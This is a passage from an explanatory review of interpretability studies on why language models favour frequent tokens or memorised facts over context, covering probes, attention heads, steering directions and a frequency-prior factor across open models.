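| Acronyms | 12.8% | 46.3% | 97.5% | 99.9% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that Llama had already computed what it needed and that the prior then shifted its output away from the correct answer. The added instruction contains no information about the letters, so any improvement must come from abilities the model already had. Fine-tuning also helped much less with two tasks whose answers are always rare strings of text: multiplying three-digit numbers and writing a letter a given number of times. After fine-tuning, counting accuracy declined with length and no longer peaked at multiples of ten.

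But fine-tuning may have taught the model the skills. Keeping the test answers out of training stops the model from memorising them, but it could still have learned a procedure that works on new words, such as taking the first letter of each. It went through its examples 50 times, which is a lot of practice at a simple procedure. Multiplication may have improved less because it is harder to learn, and a newly learned ability to count would also remove the peaks at multiples of ten. The researchers accept that fine-tuning gave the model some ability, since fine-tuning also helped with the comparison tasks.

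Learning can't explain the effect of the instruction, but the instruction could have changed how Llama approached the task, for example by making it write out more steps. The instruction also barely helped with the cipher, where the 2.6-point gain could be chance.

The most direct test did not support the claim. When Zhang and colleagues trained probes to read the correct answers from Llama's internal states, accuracy fell to 0% on answers that were not in the probes' training data. The internal states may still have contained the information, since a probe can fail to identify answers it was not trained on, but the study's evidence for this is indirect.

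### Correct counts that do not reach the output

Later studies of counting had more success with probes. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy et al., 2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with up to 9 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct answers were 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and many of the models did little better than guessing. Yet in most layers, probes at the end of the word could read the correct count with over 80% accuracy, even for words they had not been trained on. The last layers then moved probability from the correct count to the model's usual answer, which for the Qwen and Gemma base models was mostly "1".

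Some of the information disappeared earlier. In the model Datta and colleagues examined most closely, probes were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, than at the end of the word. A letter that occurs in an English word usually occurs only once, so "1" is a sensible guess for a model that is unsure. In the test, 2 and 3 were as frequent as 1, so this guess was often wrong. Datta and colleagues found similar suppression in base models and assistants, so post-training cannot be its only source.

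Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked two models how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten words. Llama 3.2 1B answered 8 and Llama 3.2 3B answered 14. A probe could read the correct count throughout both networks, but an MLP in one of the last layers wrote the wrong number. The smaller model still gave wrong answers when that MLP was switched off. When Venkatesh replaced the corresponding MLP's output in the larger model with an average, the model answered correctly for lists of 8, 9 and 11 words and was off by one for 10 and 12.

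A general preference for common numbers is an unlikely cause, because 14 is surely rarer in text than 10. Venkatesh suggests a learned association with lists of repeated words, since the 1B model counted most repeated digits correctly and the 3B model succeeded when commas or line breaks separated the words. The probe may have read the length of the prompt rather than a count of apples, because each extra "apple" adds one token.

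### Heads that favour memory or the prompt

A false statement in the prompt makes it easier to study how two specific answers compete. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models false statements, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. They paired each of 248 countries with every other country's capital and counted how often the names appear in the Pile, the training text of the Pythia models.

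Models gave the capital learned in training more often for countries that were common in the Pile. They were also less likely to accept a false capital if its name was common. A preference for common words would have made them more likely to accept Beijing than Palikir, the capital of Micronesia, so the relevant prior seems to concern facts about the cities. For example, a strong learned association between Beijing and China could make a model less likely to accept Beijing as Poland's capital.

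Yu and colleagues then measured how much each attention head in Pythia-1.4B raised the score of the remembered city relative to the false one. They chose one "memory head", which consistently favoured the remembered city, and multiplied its output by −0.7 to reverse its effect. Answers from the prompt rose from 26% to 86%, remembered answers fell from 43% to 4%, and the frequency effects disappeared. Strengthening the head had less effect, raising remembered answers only to 50%.

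This head mainly promotes geographical words and is not a general control on how much the model relies on memory. When the researchers made the same change on a wider set of facts, both memorized answers and answers from the prompt became less common.

A head's role can also change with the kind of conflict. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) identified the four heads in Gemma 2B whose removal most increased the probability of a false capital when the prompt stated it in one sentence. When a coherent paragraph supported the false capital, removing two of the four instead made the remembered capital more likely. Combining interventions that worked separately could also weaken their effect. With the paragraph in the prompt, removing three heads that each suppressed the remembered answer raised its average probability from 0.03 to 0.24, but removing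 ten raised it only to 0.14. Later heads respond to what earlier heads write, so a label such as "memory head" describes a head only in a particular setting.

### A single direction for choosing the source

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for what determines whether a model answers from memory or from context. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions such as "Only listen to the context" or "Ignore the context" when a passage contradicted information stored in its weights. By comparing the model's internal states under the two instructions, they found a direction in the residual stream at layer 16, meaning a fixed pattern of numbers that can be more or less strongly present. After they removed the instruction, setting the pattern's strength to 6 produced answers from the passage, and setting it to −6 produced answers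 from memory.

The model answered correctly under both settings for 83% of questions, compared with 95% with written instructions. The same direction worked in the version without this training and, with ten examples in the prompt, in the base model, so pre-training had probably already created it. The researchers found similar directions in Gemma 2 and Mistral. An unbiased reader also needs to switch between a document and memory, so having this control is not evidence of bias.

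Zhang and colleagues tried the same direction on Llama 3, hoping that more reliance on context would improve counting and acronyms. Accuracy instead fell from 11.5% to 9.5% in counting and from 12.8% to 3.9% in acronyms. Minder and colleagues had noted that their control works best when the model can copy the answer from the passage, and a row of letters contains no number to copy. Zhang and colleagues then tried removing a direction that represents the overall frequency of tokens. Counting accuracy rose to 19.8%, but acronym accuracy fell to 6.7%, and they count this attempt as a failure too. Overall frequency may be the wrong prior to remove, since Llama's prior for a count or an acronym depends on the question.

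Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, had slightly more success with overall frequency. They found a direction in the model's final conversion step that closely reproduces how common each token is in text, and used it to split each prediction into two factors:

P(w | context) ∝ P(w)^λ × L(w).

Here P(w) is the token's overall frequency, L(w) is everything else that affects its score, and λ is the strength of the frequency prior. If one token is 1,000 times as common as another, its advantage is thousandfold at λ = 1 but only about twofold at λ = 0.1. In ordinary text, λ fell as the models read more of a passage and rose sharply when the researchers spliced in a different article. The models therefore relied less on frequency when the context was informative, as a rational reasoner would.

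On school mathematics problems, reducing λ by 35% raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B from 87.7% to about 89.5%. In one problem, the original model split cookies among four friends but left out the host. With a lower λ, it wrote the less common word "invited" instead of a comma, then included the host. Accuracy improved at the best setting in all nine models tested, but the gain was statistically significant in only two. Because L(w) is defined as whatever remains after removing the frequency component, the formula fits any prediction, and a particular value of λ does not indicate a bias.

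### Overridden answers and imitation

A model can represent the correct answer internally and still be imitating a mistaken character. To predict what the character will say, it may use both the fact and the character's mistake, and later layers may then replace the fact with the mistake.

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) found that the kind of text a prompt appears to be can determine whether a model prefers the answer in the prompt or the one it remembers from training. After a false statement about a capital, Qwen3-14B almost always preferred the false capital when a plain question followed. When the text instead continued with "Of course, the capital of [country] is", it preferred the remembered capital in 95% of cases. A writer who begins with "Of course" may well be correcting the previous sentence, so the model may be predicting text well rather than changing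 what it treats as true.

Probes could also show what the model's internal states contain when the missing-person question appears in a police leaflet and when it appears in a crime drama. If those states contained the correct answer in both cases but the output followed the genre, imitation would be the better explanation. If the model favored the familiar answer in both, despite strong evidence and a clear request for the truth, an overweighted prior would be more likely. Imitation is already a poor explanation for the list of apples, since few writers would see ten words and write "14".

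Evidence from inside the network is also relevant to McCoy and colleagues' argument that a model that decodes ciphers unreliably should favor common text. If a probe can recover the answer almost perfectly from the network's activations, the network contains more reliable information about the answer than its output suggests. But the probe is trained separately, and the model's later layers may be unable to use the same information.

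### From small open models to frontier models

These experiments require access to a model's internal numbers, so outside researchers run them on open models, and most of those described here have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Results from one model often don't hold in another. Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the world-capitals test on 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models generally gave remembered answers more often, but the effect of a country's frequency was clear in only 17 models and absent in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Those two models may have seen even rare countries often enough for frequency not to matter, or the researchers' word counts may not match the models' training text. Post-training had no consistent effect. It made remembered capitals 41 percentage points more common in the Ministral-3 assistants, but 10 points less common in Qwen3.

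Liu and colleagues found the frequency direction in every model they examined, including one with 405 billion parameters. Its influence tended to shrink as models grew, and in Llama 3.1 70B it became negative in long passages, so the model slightly suppressed common tokens. It was also weaker in 12 of 13 versions trained further, mostly for reasoning or mathematics. The bias toward common tokens is therefore probably weaker in current frontier models than in Llama 3 8B. Associations between particular people, facts and situations need not weaken in the same way, because models that predict text better also learn more of them.
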